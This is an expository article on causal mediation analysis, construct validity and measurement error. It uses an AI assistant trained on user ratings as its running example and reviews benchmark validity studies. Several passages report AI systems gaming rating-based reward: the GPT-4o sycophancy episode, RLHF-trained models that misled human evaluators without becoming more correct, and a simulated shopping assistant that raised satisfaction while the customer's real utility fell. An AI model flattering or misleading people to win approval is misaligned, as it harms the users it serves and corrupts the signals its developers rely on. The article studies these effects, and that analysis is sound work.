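# Treating an unmeasured goal as a causal variable: constructs, measurement error and causal abstraction

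## The causal question, and why the goal is missing from the data

People who run schools, hospitals and software companies often judge their actions by a number that stands in for something they care about more. A school that wants its pupils to learn, for example, looks at test scores. The goal is what an action is meant to advance, and the proxy is the number people try to raise in its place. An action can raise the proxy by advancing the goal or by some route that leaves the goal unchanged. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, tries to divide an effect between such routes. It normally needs data on the variable in the middle, which here is the goal, and nobody has direct measurements of goals such as learning, health or helpfulness.

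Suppose a company changes the way it trains an AI assistant. It randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one and asks them to rate the answers. The new version gets higher ratings, and the company wants to know whether its answers are also more helpful. Let A be the change in training (0 for the old version, 1 for the new), P the user's rating, and G how much the answer helps the user. The company's data include A and P but not G. They also include expert grades of the same answers (M1) and a later record of whether the user's task succeeded (M2), which are evidence about G but not G itself.

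Something similar happened in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Small randomised trials suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts and anger. The trial results may well have been accurate about what users liked, but they did not show why users liked it.

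### Graphs, interventions and mediators

A causal model describes a system in a way that lets us work out what would happen if somebody changed part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the approach to the statistics of the 1920s, particularly the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. The model is usually drawn as a graph in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graph represents a set of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment gives its variable's value as a function of the variables with arrows into it plus an error term for everything left out.

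An intervention is a change to one of those assignments. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it as replacing the rule that normally sets a variable with a chosen value and deleting the arrows into that variable. Everything downstream still responds by the same rules as before. Intervening to set a value is different from observing that the variable has that value. If the company selects answers that got five stars, it will probably find helpful ones among them, but editing the database to give every answer five stars would not help anyone.

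*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings at an above-baseline rate. But the people who have such conversations may differ from other users in many ways, so we can't infer from this finding how ratings would change if a developer trained a model toward or away from having them.

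A mediator is a variable that an action changes and that in turn changes an outcome. In the running example, the company hopes that G is a mediator between A and P. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, distinguish mediators from confounders, which are common causes of two variables, and from colliders, which are common effects. They warn that analysts generally cannot determine a variable's role from statistical analysis and have to decide it beforehand from knowledge of the subject. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that reasoning about interventions requires assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics.

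### Splitting the effect

The simplest model of the example has two equations. Measure G and P as deviations from their averages under the old training, so that no constants are needed:

G = aA + u

P = bG + cA + v

Here a is how much the change in training raises helpfulness, b is how much an extra unit of helpfulness raises the rating, and c is how much the change raises the rating when helpfulness stays the same. The terms u and v are errors that average zero. Putting the first equation into the second gives

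P = (ab + c)A + (bu + v).

The total effect of the change on ratings is therefore ab + c, where ab is the indirect effect through helpfulness and c is the direct effect. A randomised trial that records only ratings gives the sum, and very different combinations of indirect and direct effects can have the same sum. The numbers below are invented, with a total effect of 0.4 in every row.

| What the new training did | a | b | c | Indirect effect, ab | Total effect |
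|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made answers more helpful | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Made answers more helpful and more flattering | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Made answers more flattering only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Made answers less helpful and much more flattering | −0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The two lower rows have counterparts in experiments where researchers could score the goal. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of people's judgements, score highly. They used reading questions and programming problems with known correct answers, and asked people to evaluate outputs without knowing which version of the model had produced them. After training, evaluators approved outputs more often, by 9.4 and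 6.0 percentage points in two reading set-ups and by 14.3 in programming, but correctness barely rose. If correctness is the goal, a is close to zero, so the indirect effect in the linear model is also close to zero, whatever the value of b.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found the pattern in the bottom row. They trained a shopping assistant on feedback given at the end of each conversation and scored true utility by whether the customer got a suitable product at a good price. Satisfaction ratings rose during training while utility fell, eventually below zero. Language models simulated the customers in these training runs, so the result shows that the pattern can arise but is weaker evidence about how often it does among real users.

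The two effects can also cancel. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that an indirect effect can exist when the total effect is zero. For example, a franker assistant might raise ratings by giving better advice and lower them about as much by annoying people. Ratings would then stay flat even though the advice had improved, so a company that asks about helpfulness only when ratings change will miss some improvements.

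Calling c a "direct" effect is slightly misleading. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that "direct" can only mean "not mediated by the variable we named", because the direct effect would always be zero if every intermediate step were included. In the running example, c includes the effects of flattery, tone, formatting, speed and anything else that changes the rating at a fixed level of helpfulness, and some of these are harmless.

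Flattery is at least a plausible contributor to users' approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two studies rated the quality of a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher than that of a non-sycophantic model's. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to versions of one assistant with different instructions. On a five-point scale, people who discussed policy questions with the version told to put accuracy first rated it about 0.8 points less respectful than people rated the version with no special instructions. In a separate writing study, the quality of people's final emails did not differ detectably between versions. The ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks, and an automated grader scored the emails, so the two results don't establish that the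 instructions affected approval directly and not through the quality of the work. The instructions also changed agreement and tone together, so Naveed and Fain could not say which of the two had lowered approval of the accuracy-first version.

### When effects do not simply add

The total effect equals the sum ab + c only because the equations are linear. If users reward helpfulness more under the new training, perhaps because the answers are easier to follow, the second equation gains a term dAG, and the total effect becomes ab + c + ad. The term ad arises only when the training changes and helpfulness also rises, so it can't be attributed to either route alone.

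Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives definitions that do not rely on linearity. Applied to the example, they run as follows.

- The natural indirect effect is the average change in ratings if the company kept the old training but each answer became as helpful as it would have been under the new one.
- The natural direct effect is the average change in ratings if the company switched to the new training but each answer stayed as helpful as it would have been under the old one.

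In the linear model these reduce to ab and c. The extra term leaves both unchanged, with ad left over. Pearl separates both from the controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator at one chosen level for everybody. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it keeps aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug then does nothing. If aspirin is instead fixed at some positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

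The natural effects are of practical use when we want to know how much of a difference would remain after blocking one causal route. Pearl's example is a ban on asking job applicants their gender. If employers have no other sign of it, the ban blocks gender's direct effect on hiring, and any remaining difference in hiring comes through qualifications. Similarly, a company that could remove the flattery from its new model while keeping the improvements in substance would want to know how much of the rise in ratings would remain.

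### Why randomising the change does not randomise the goal

Estimating the split from data requires assuming that two kinds of confounding are absent, even if G is fully observed. Imai and colleagues call these two assumptions together sequential ignorability.

- Nothing unaccounted for influences both the action and either the goal or the proxy. Random assignment of A secures this.
- Among cases with the same action, and the same values of whatever background variables the analyst adjusts for, nothing else influences both the goal and the proxy. Random assignment of A does not secure this.

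The company randomly assigns people to the new version, but it doesn't randomize which answers are helpful. Easy requests tend to get helpful answers, and people with easy requests may also be in a better mood when they rate. If so, helpful answers would get higher ratings within each version even if helpfulness had no effect on the rating.

In the linear model this means that u and v are correlated. If r is their covariance divided by the variance of u, then in a large sample a regression of P on G and A estimates b as b + r and c as c − ar. With the values in the second row of the table and an r of 0.4, the regression gives 1.2 for b and 0.1 for c. The analyst concludes that 0.3 of the total effect of 0.4 ran through helpfulness, when the true figure is 0.2. The estimates of a and the total effect are still right, but the division between routes, which the company asked about, is wrong.

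Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment from political psychology. Researchers randomly assigned 136 students to see one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which framed it either as a free-speech matter or as a threat to public order. They asked whether the framing changed tolerance of the Klan by changing how much students cared about public order. But they could not randomise that attitude, and conservative students might care more about order and also be more tolerant of the rally, whichever report they saw.

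Measuring more variables helps only up to a point. If the new training makes answers longer, and length affects both how much an answer helps and how impressed the user is, then length is a confounder that the training has changed. Imai and colleagues explain that adjusting for such a variable, even a perfectly measured one, does not recover the natural effects without a further assumption. Researchers also cannot confirm from the data that no hidden confounder remains, so Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how strong one would have to be to overturn the result.

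The obvious remedy, randomising G as well, seems hard to carry out. An experimenter can insert errors into some answers or cut the useful paragraph from others, but each edit also changes tone, length or confidence, which may themselves affect ratings. Pearl adds that even an experiment that randomised both variables would need a further no-confounding condition to estimate the natural effects, because they depend on what the same case would have done under both versions, and each case receives only one.

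### Goodhart's law in its causal form

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds. Regressional Goodhart needs no intervention. If a proxy is the goal plus noise, selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents exploit the proxy for their own aims. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself changes how the proxy and the goal are related.

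They describe three ways this can happen. First, someone may set the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades and no pupil learns anything. Second, someone may intervene on a variable between the goal and the proxy. Liang and colleagues attribute their result to one such variable, the user's impression at the end of a conversation. Satisfaction at that moment depends on how the user expects things to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. Third, someone may intervene on a shared cause. If a teacher drills general test-taking skill, scores on two tests may both rise, but one score is likely to be a poorer guide to the other afterwards. Intervening on a mere correlate does no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A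 model trained towards length then produces longer answers of the same quality.

In the running example, altered grades and managed impressions both belong in c. The equations also show why a proxy's good track record gives only limited assurance. Under the old training, the correlation between ratings and helpfulness depends on b and the two error terms, but not on a or c. So even if ratings had tracked helpfulness closely for years, the next change in training could raise them without increasing helpfulness.

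### Two separate difficulties

Wen and colleagues could see that approval had risen more than correctness because their tasks had an answer key. Most requests to an assistant have none, and G might be missing from the data for two quite different reasons.

Helpfulness may be a real quantity that everybody measures badly. The company can use the expert grade or the task record instead, but experts misjudge and tasks fail for unrelated reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one large set of human ratings, identical content received scores across the entire scale. Besides making the estimate less precise, such errors can make an effect that ran through the goal appear to bypass it. The analysis therefore needs an explicit account of how each measure depends on G and what else affects it.

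The other possibility is that helpfulness is not one variable. The same paper notes that "quality" has several dimensions, and the one that dominates a rating may depend on what is salient at the moment. Suppose that correcting a factual error and rewording a clumsy paragraph both count as one unit of extra help, but users notice the rewording and miss the correction. Then "raise G by one unit" describes two interventions with different effects on the rating, and b has no single value. Hiring more experts would not fix this, because even a perfect score for G would not show which change had produced it.

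## How a measurement model ties a goal to observations

The company in the running example has to infer helpfulness, G, from its expert grades (M1) and task records (M2). Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. They call such an attribute a construct and infer it from several observed variables, called indicators, because they can't observe it directly. A measurement model specifies how the indicators depend on the construct and on error. Writing down such a model is easier than finding grounds for believing that the indicators reflect helpfulness and not, for instance, how polished the answers look.

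### Evidence that an indicator measures the construct

An employer can check whether a block-handling test is useful by comparing people's scores with their later performance at work. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to validate a test when no such criterion is good enough. In their view, a test has construct validity to the extent that differences in the construct account for differences in the scores.

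They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In the example, further studies find that the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This supports the anxiety reading, because a test of ambition would probably correlate with both social class and vocational aims.

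These predictions come from a theory about how the construct relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called this theory a nomological network, an interlocking set of laws, at least some of which must involve things people can observe. A network for helpfulness might include the claim that users who get a helpful answer seldom need to ask again. People who hold different theories can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the second may conclude from a study that a test measures aggressiveness, while the first concludes from the same study that it does not. Two managers could disagree about a measure of helpfulness in the same way if only one of them thinks helpfulness includes telling users unwelcome truths.

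None of the indicators has to be beyond doubt at the start. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. The readings then proved more regular than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained them, so people came to trust thermometers over touch. Similarly, the company might begin by checking the task record against expert grades and end up trusting the record more than the grades.

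Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which resembles the company's problem. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their thinking in school, the rise in scores is evidence for the test's validity, but if it improves only their test-taking, the same rise is evidence against it. In the notation of the running example, the coaching works through ab in the first case and through c in the second. A rating that a developer can raise by adding flattery is, to that extent, a poor measure of helpfulness.

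They preferred to estimate how far a test measures its construct rather than simply call the test "valid". Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and we define creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 36% (0.60 squared). The true share would lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than the label "valid". According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed this advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

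Correlations between indicators can mislead when the indicators share a method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every score reflects both the trait that somebody wants to measure and the way they measure it. They asked for convergent evidence, which is agreement between independent measures of the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement between measures of different traits. To get both, researchers measure several traits by several methods and tabulate all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

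- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially.
- They should correlate more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also correlate more than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should show the same pattern of relations to one another whichever method is in use.

In real data, two measures of the same trait often agreed less than measures of different traits made by the same method. In one data set from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test scored the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated only between 0.10 and 0.16. A child whom classmates rated as courteous tended to be rated as honest too, but the courtesy rating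 barely predicted the child's courtesy score on the word-association test.

The company could run this check by asking both users and experts to rate helpfulness and politeness separately. If users' helpfulness ratings correlated more strongly with their own politeness ratings than with the experts' helpfulness grades, the company would have reason to think a general impression was driving the users' answers.

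### Constructs that cause their indicators, and constructs made of them

So far the construct has been something that lies behind the indicators and produces them. Measurement theorists call this a reflective model. In a formative model the arrows run the other way, and the indicators make up the construct. For the running example, the two graphs are:

Reflective: A → G, with G → M1, G → M2 and G → P

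Formative: A → X1, A → X2 and A → X3, with X1 → G, X2 → G and X3 → G

Here X1, X2 and X3 might be an answer's accuracy, clarity and completeness. Adding an arrow from A to P in the reflective graph lets A affect ratings directly.

In the reflective model, an intervention that raises G by one unit shifts every indicator by a fixed amount, however the company brings it about. Changing an indicator doesn't change G. In the formative model, the arrows into G stand for a calculation, such as a weighted average of accuracy, clarity and completeness, so G can't change while these components stay the same. Raising G requires raising at least one component, and "raise helpfulness by one unit" doesn't specify which. b may then have no single value, as with the corrected error and the reworded paragraph.

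*Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) applies both kinds of model to questionnaires that patients fill in. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression, and researchers usually treat it as reflective, meaning that depression causes symptoms such as tiredness and loss of interest. Dropping a question would then make the measurement less accurate without changing what it measures. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Franklin and colleagues think a formative model is more plausible here, because "quality of life" summarises a person's mobility and pain and does not cause them. Under that model, dropping mobility would change the construct.

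The choice affects what researchers have to assume when they study a treatment. To estimate the effect of cognitive behavioural therapy on depression from PHQ-9 scores, they have to assume that the therapy affects the answers only through depression. This assumption would fail if the therapy merely reduced overeating, which would improve the answer about appetite and so the total score. Franklin and colleagues consider such failures hard to imagine for many of the questions, because feelings of hopelessness, for example, are so specific to depression. A star rating is not so specific to helpfulness. With the EQ-5D, the effect on quality of life combines the effects on five dimensions. Researchers using routine records have to deal with confounding for each effect, and the total may not show that one dimension improved while another worsened.

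An advantage of formative models is that someone can settle the definition. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes them as "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or an authority decides which criteria make up the construct. The company could define helpfulness as half accuracy, a quarter clarity and a quarter completeness. It would then know exactly what G was, although it might later find that G was not what it cared about.

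The fact that indicators behave as a reflective model predicts is only weak evidence that the construct itself has causal effects. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) distinguishes a basic reflective model, which only relates the indicators to the construct, from a structural one, which also assumes that all other variables are related to the indicators only through the construct. The basic model allows indicators to have effects of their own. For example, if the company displayed the expert's grade beside each answer, a high grade could raise the user's rating whether or not the answer helped.

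### Finding the loadings

Reflective models usually take the form of a factor equation. For the expert grade it is

M1 = λ1G + e1

The loading λ1 is how much the grade rises when helpfulness rises by one unit. The error e1 covers everything else that moves the grade, such as a strict expert or a confusing instruction. In the simplest version, the errors average zero and are unrelated to the construct and to one another. The relation between helpfulness and the grade need not be linear. *Position* (2025), which argues for evaluating AI with tests designed for it instead of tests designed for humans, notes that non-linear measurement models may be useful in evaluating machine learning systems.

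Helpfulness has no natural unit, so the size of the loading depends on the unit we choose for G. If we measured G in units half as large, every value of G would double, every loading would halve, and the equation would predict the same grades. We therefore can't use data to choose between the two scales. Analysts set the scale by convention, either by setting the construct's variance to 1 or by setting one indicator's loading to 1, which puts the construct in that indicator's units. They also choose a direction, so that a higher G means more help.

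The statement that new training raised helpfulness by 0.5 depends on the convention, and means little until the unit is defined. The indirect effect, ab, is the same whichever unit is chosen, because halving the unit doubles a and halves b.

With the scale fixed, three indicators are enough to find the loadings without ever observing G. Take only answers from the old version, so that A is constant, and use the user's rating as the third indicator. For simplicity, treat all three as continuous scores. Suppose the true loadings are 1 for the expert grade, 0.8 for the rating and 0.5 for the task record, and the variance of G is 1. Because the errors are unrelated to G and to one another, the covariance of any two indicators is the product of their loadings:

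- grade and rating: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
- grade and task record: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- rating and task record: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The company can calculate these three covariances from its data. It then multiplies the two that involve the grade and divides by the one that does not:

0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1

This is the square of the grade's loading, because the other two loadings cancel: (λ1λP)(λ1λ2) / (λPλ2) = λ1². The grade's loading is therefore 1, and dividing the first two covariances by it gives 0.8 and 0.5 for the others. Two indicators would not have been enough, because a covariance of 0.5 between the grade and the task record fits loadings of 1 and 0.5, loadings of 0.5 and 1, and infinitely many other pairs equally well.

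The calculation depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. Suppose experts and users both like long answers, whether or not the length helps, and this adds 0.2 to the covariance between grade and rating. The company now gets 1.0 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for the squared loading of the grade. The three loadings come out at about 1.12, 0.89 and 0.45 instead of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. These estimates include the shared taste for length as part of helpfulness, and they understate the loading of the task record, the only indicator that taste doesn't affect. The data can't reveal the mistake, because three covariances always determine three loadings exactly. A fourth indicator would give six covariances for four loadings, which would allow some check of the model.

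The calculation also does not remove confounding between helpfulness and ratings. When there is confounding, the rating's loading is b + r, the same value a regression on a perfectly measured G would give, so measuring helpfulness better would not remove r.

Fixing the units is not enough to identify several constructs at once. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain that if the constructs are independent and normally distributed, an analyst can replace them with rotated mixtures of themselves, adjust the loadings, and fit the data equally well. For example, the two factors behind a set of grades might be accuracy and tone, or two different blends of accuracy and tone. One remedy they describe is to assume that each construct has at least two "anchor features", which are observed variables that depend on that construct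 alone. The only rotations that preserve this pattern are trivial relabellings of the constructs.

### Anchoring "value" on Twitter

An anchor can also be a single observation whose relation to the construct researchers are willing to assume. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used one to estimate whether Twitter users valued the notifications that a machine-learning system sent them. The platform recorded behaviours such as clicks, replies and retweets, but a person may reply to a tweet because it made them angry. Milli and colleagues treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, and drew a graph in which it affected almost every recorded behaviour. They wanted to estimate the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it.

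Their anchor was a button labelled "See less often". They assumed that nobody who clicks it values the notification, so the probability of value given a click is zero. Call the click S. The method needs three assumptions about it:

- Whatever else the user did, the probability of clicking the button differs between notifications the user values and notifications the user does not value.
- Clicking the button doesn't affect the other behaviours in the model. This is plausible for strong feedback, which usually comes last.
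- Once a user has clicked the button, the other direct causes of that click carry no further information about value. On Twitter these were seeing the notification in the app's notifications tab, clicking on it, and opening it from the phone's home screen.

To see how the anchor identifies value, take 1,000 notifications that all drew the same pattern of other behaviour. Suppose users click "See less often" on 10% of the notifications they don't value and on none that they do. If they clicked it on 30 of the 1,000, then 300 must have been unwanted and 700 valued. (These numbers are invented.) More generally, for each pattern of behaviour B, the observed clicks satisfy

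P(S=1, B) = P(S=1 | V=1, B) P(V=1, B) + P(S=1 | V=0, B) P(V=0, B)

and a matching equation holds for notifications without a click. If we know the two click rates, these are two equations in two unknowns, P(V=1, B) and P(V=0, B). They have a single solution as long as the click rates differ, which the first assumption guarantees.

Because nobody observes V, the click rates cannot be measured directly. The second assumption means that they depend only on value and on the button's other direct causes. The third lets Milli and colleagues calculate them from the recorded behaviour and three other inputs, including the anchor's probability of zero and the overall share of notifications that users value. They set this share at one half, reasoning that changing it mainly rescales the results.

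The remaining input is how often the direct causes occur with valued notifications and with unvalued ones. To estimate it, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They also assumed that users treat valued notifications the same way in both sets, and likewise unvalued ones. In another invented example, if users opened 2% of the random notifications and 6% of the chosen ones, the opening rate would be 2% for unvalued notifications and 10% for valued ones, because the average of 2% and 10% is 6%.

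Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic and warn that it needs care. If the algorithm has a history of optimising for clicks, users may click more on what it chooses for reasons unrelated to value. In the invented figures, part of the rise from 2% to 6% might come from teasing headlines, but the calculation attributes all of it to value. The change from random to algorithmic selection is an action in the sense of the running example, and the calculation assumes that this action affects behaviour only through the construct. This assumption is an instance of measurement invariance, the condition that indicators relate to the construct in the same way with and without the action. It is a strong assumption here, because the system's operators built the method when they suspected that engagement and value had diverged.

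The results, from three days of data, also depended on the graph. Users were more likely to click "See less often" after clicking on or opening a notification, probably because they wanted to see what it was first. When the graph had no arrows for this effect, most behaviours lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the notification. The table gives this probability given one behaviour, starting from 0.5.

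| Behaviour | Without the arrows | With the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Marked as favourite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeted | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

The full model also captured combinations that would be hard to specify by hand. A long period of activity in the app implied a probability of 0.906 if the user had opened the notification from the home screen, but only 0.641 if the user had clicked on it in the notifications tab. A user in the tab was already using the app, so less of the time spent there can be attributed to the notification.

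A simpler version, which assumed that all behaviours were independent given value, produced negative "probabilities" for eight of the thirteen behaviours. Such impossible results are a sign that the assumptions are wrong. In the full model, only the estimate for users who turned the notifications off was still negative, and only slightly.

The ordering in the right-hand column is sensible, but it is limited evidence of validity because Milli and colleagues expected roughly this ordering and revised the graph after an earlier version failed to produce it. They did not compare the estimates with what users said they valued, although they suggest surveys as a further test. Choosing a good anchor depends on knowing why people click it. They did not use the favourite button because people mark tweets as favourites to save them for later or to end a conversation.

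### How well AI benchmarks meet these standards

Developers measure many of their goals with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how carefully benchmark builders deal with construct validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose 445 papers and coded each one.

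About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 61% treated what they were measuring as a composite of several abilities. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, but that figure is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement. Reviewers agreed moderately on the 46 papers that were coded twice (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

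Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to test benchmark scores directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to answer format. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

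The capability benchmarks converged but did not discriminate well. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as rankings on different reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other. Many safety benchmarks did not converge. Correlations between benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detection of unsafe content were often close to zero or negative.

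Desai and colleagues also found strong method effects, much like those in the schoolchildren's ratings. They compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to test whether two benchmarks ranked models alike because they shared a concept or a scoring format. When they separated benchmarks scored by a language model from all others, a shared format strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53) and a shared concept did not (−0.06). When they divided the benchmarks into three formats instead, both mattered, but format still mattered about twice as much. A company that had one language model grade helpfulness, honesty and clarity might therefore see the three scores rise together because of biases in the grader.

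Individual benchmarks can be mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people who go to the gym together is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain this information. A biased model may get this wrong, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Other labels matched the results well. Models that scored high on refusing harmful requests tended to score low on tests of over-refusal, as the designers of those tests intended.

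Weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. If "safety" or "bias" is a composite, its components need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five distinct indicators. Low correlations are evidence against a reflective model of the concept. Whether they are evidence against the benchmark depends on which model its designers had in mind, and many designers never state this.

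The high correlations between capability benchmarks are ambiguous too, since a model that is better in general may score higher on everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined this by using the factor equation to fit five factors to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from parsing logical formulas to spotting sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and model size (the number of parameters) explained 47% of that factor's variation. An analyst who named this factor "reasoning" might mostly have been measuring model size.

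Kearns proposed a model in which size affects the capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve. It found two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of a single dominant one. Most of that improvement seems to come from the curve, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split. The new factors still correlated with size. Kearns's model also predicted scores on held-out subtasks with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. All of his factor models fitted acceptably by the usual statistical standards, including the one with the suspicious dominant factor, so good fit alone could not show whether a factor was a capability or a stand-in for size.

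## Random error in the measured goal makes a real pathway look partly bypassed

The company's simplest analysis would treat the expert grade, M1, as helpfulness itself and regress ratings on the training version and the grade. Suppose the grade is a good measure by ordinary standards. It rises by one unit when helpfulness does, and the experts' mistakes average zero and are unrelated to helpfulness. The mistakes are also nondifferential, meaning that among equally helpful answers they don't depend on which version wrote the answer or how the user rated it. The company will still misestimate how much of the training's effect on ratings goes through helpfulness. If the new training raised ratings only by making answers more helpful, part of the effect will appear to bypass helpfulness.

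Schuler and colleagues observe that researchers have discussed this problem much less than confounding, and published studies rarely correct for it. In *Errors-in-Variables Regression as a Viable Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Hayes, Allison and Alexander found 84 articles with a mediation analysis published in *Psychological Science* from 2020 to 2025. All 84 reported reliabilities for their measures, and none had a mediator free of random error, yet 82 did not account for that error.

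### How the split goes wrong

Take the linear model with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0. The new training raises helpfulness by one unit, each unit raises the rating by 2, and there is no other route, so the whole effect of 2 is indirect. Among answers from the same version, let helpfulness have a variance of 1. The grade is

M1 = G + e

where the noise e has a variance of 2/3. Assume for now that nothing confounds helpfulness and ratings. The analysis then runs as follows.

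1. The company estimates the effect of the training on the grade. The noise averages zero under both versions, so the average grade rises exactly as much as average helpfulness does, by 1. Error does no harm here.
2. It estimates the slope of ratings on grades among answers from the same version. A slope is a covariance divided by a variance. The covariance is 2 × 1 = 2, the same as it would be with G, because the noise is unrelated to ratings. But the variance of the grades is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, so the slope is 2 / (5/3) = 1.2 instead of 2.
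3. It multiplies the two and gets an indirect effect of 1.2. The total effect is still 2, so the regression assigns the remaining 0.8 to the direct effect.

The slope shrinks by a factor of 0.6, which is the share of the grade's variance, among answers from the same version, that comes from helpfulness. This share is the conditional reliability of the grade. Writing it as ρ, the large-sample results are

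estimated indirect effect = ρab

estimated direct effect = c + (1 − ρ)ab

and they add up to the true total, ab + c. The result doesn't depend on the grade having a loading of 1, since the indirect effect is the same in any units.

The 0.8 can be worked out from two answers that both got a grade of 1, one from each version. Average helpfulness is 0 under the old training and 1 under the new. A grade of 1 is high for an old answer, so some of it is probably random error, and our best estimate of that answer's helpfulness is 0.6. For a new answer the same grade is average, and the best estimate is 1. The regression treats the two answers as equally helpful, but the new one is on average 0.4 units more helpful, which adds 0.8 points to its rating. The regression counts those points as part of the direct effect.

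The table applies the same reliability of 0.6 to the four kinds of training from the first section, each with a total effect of 0.4.

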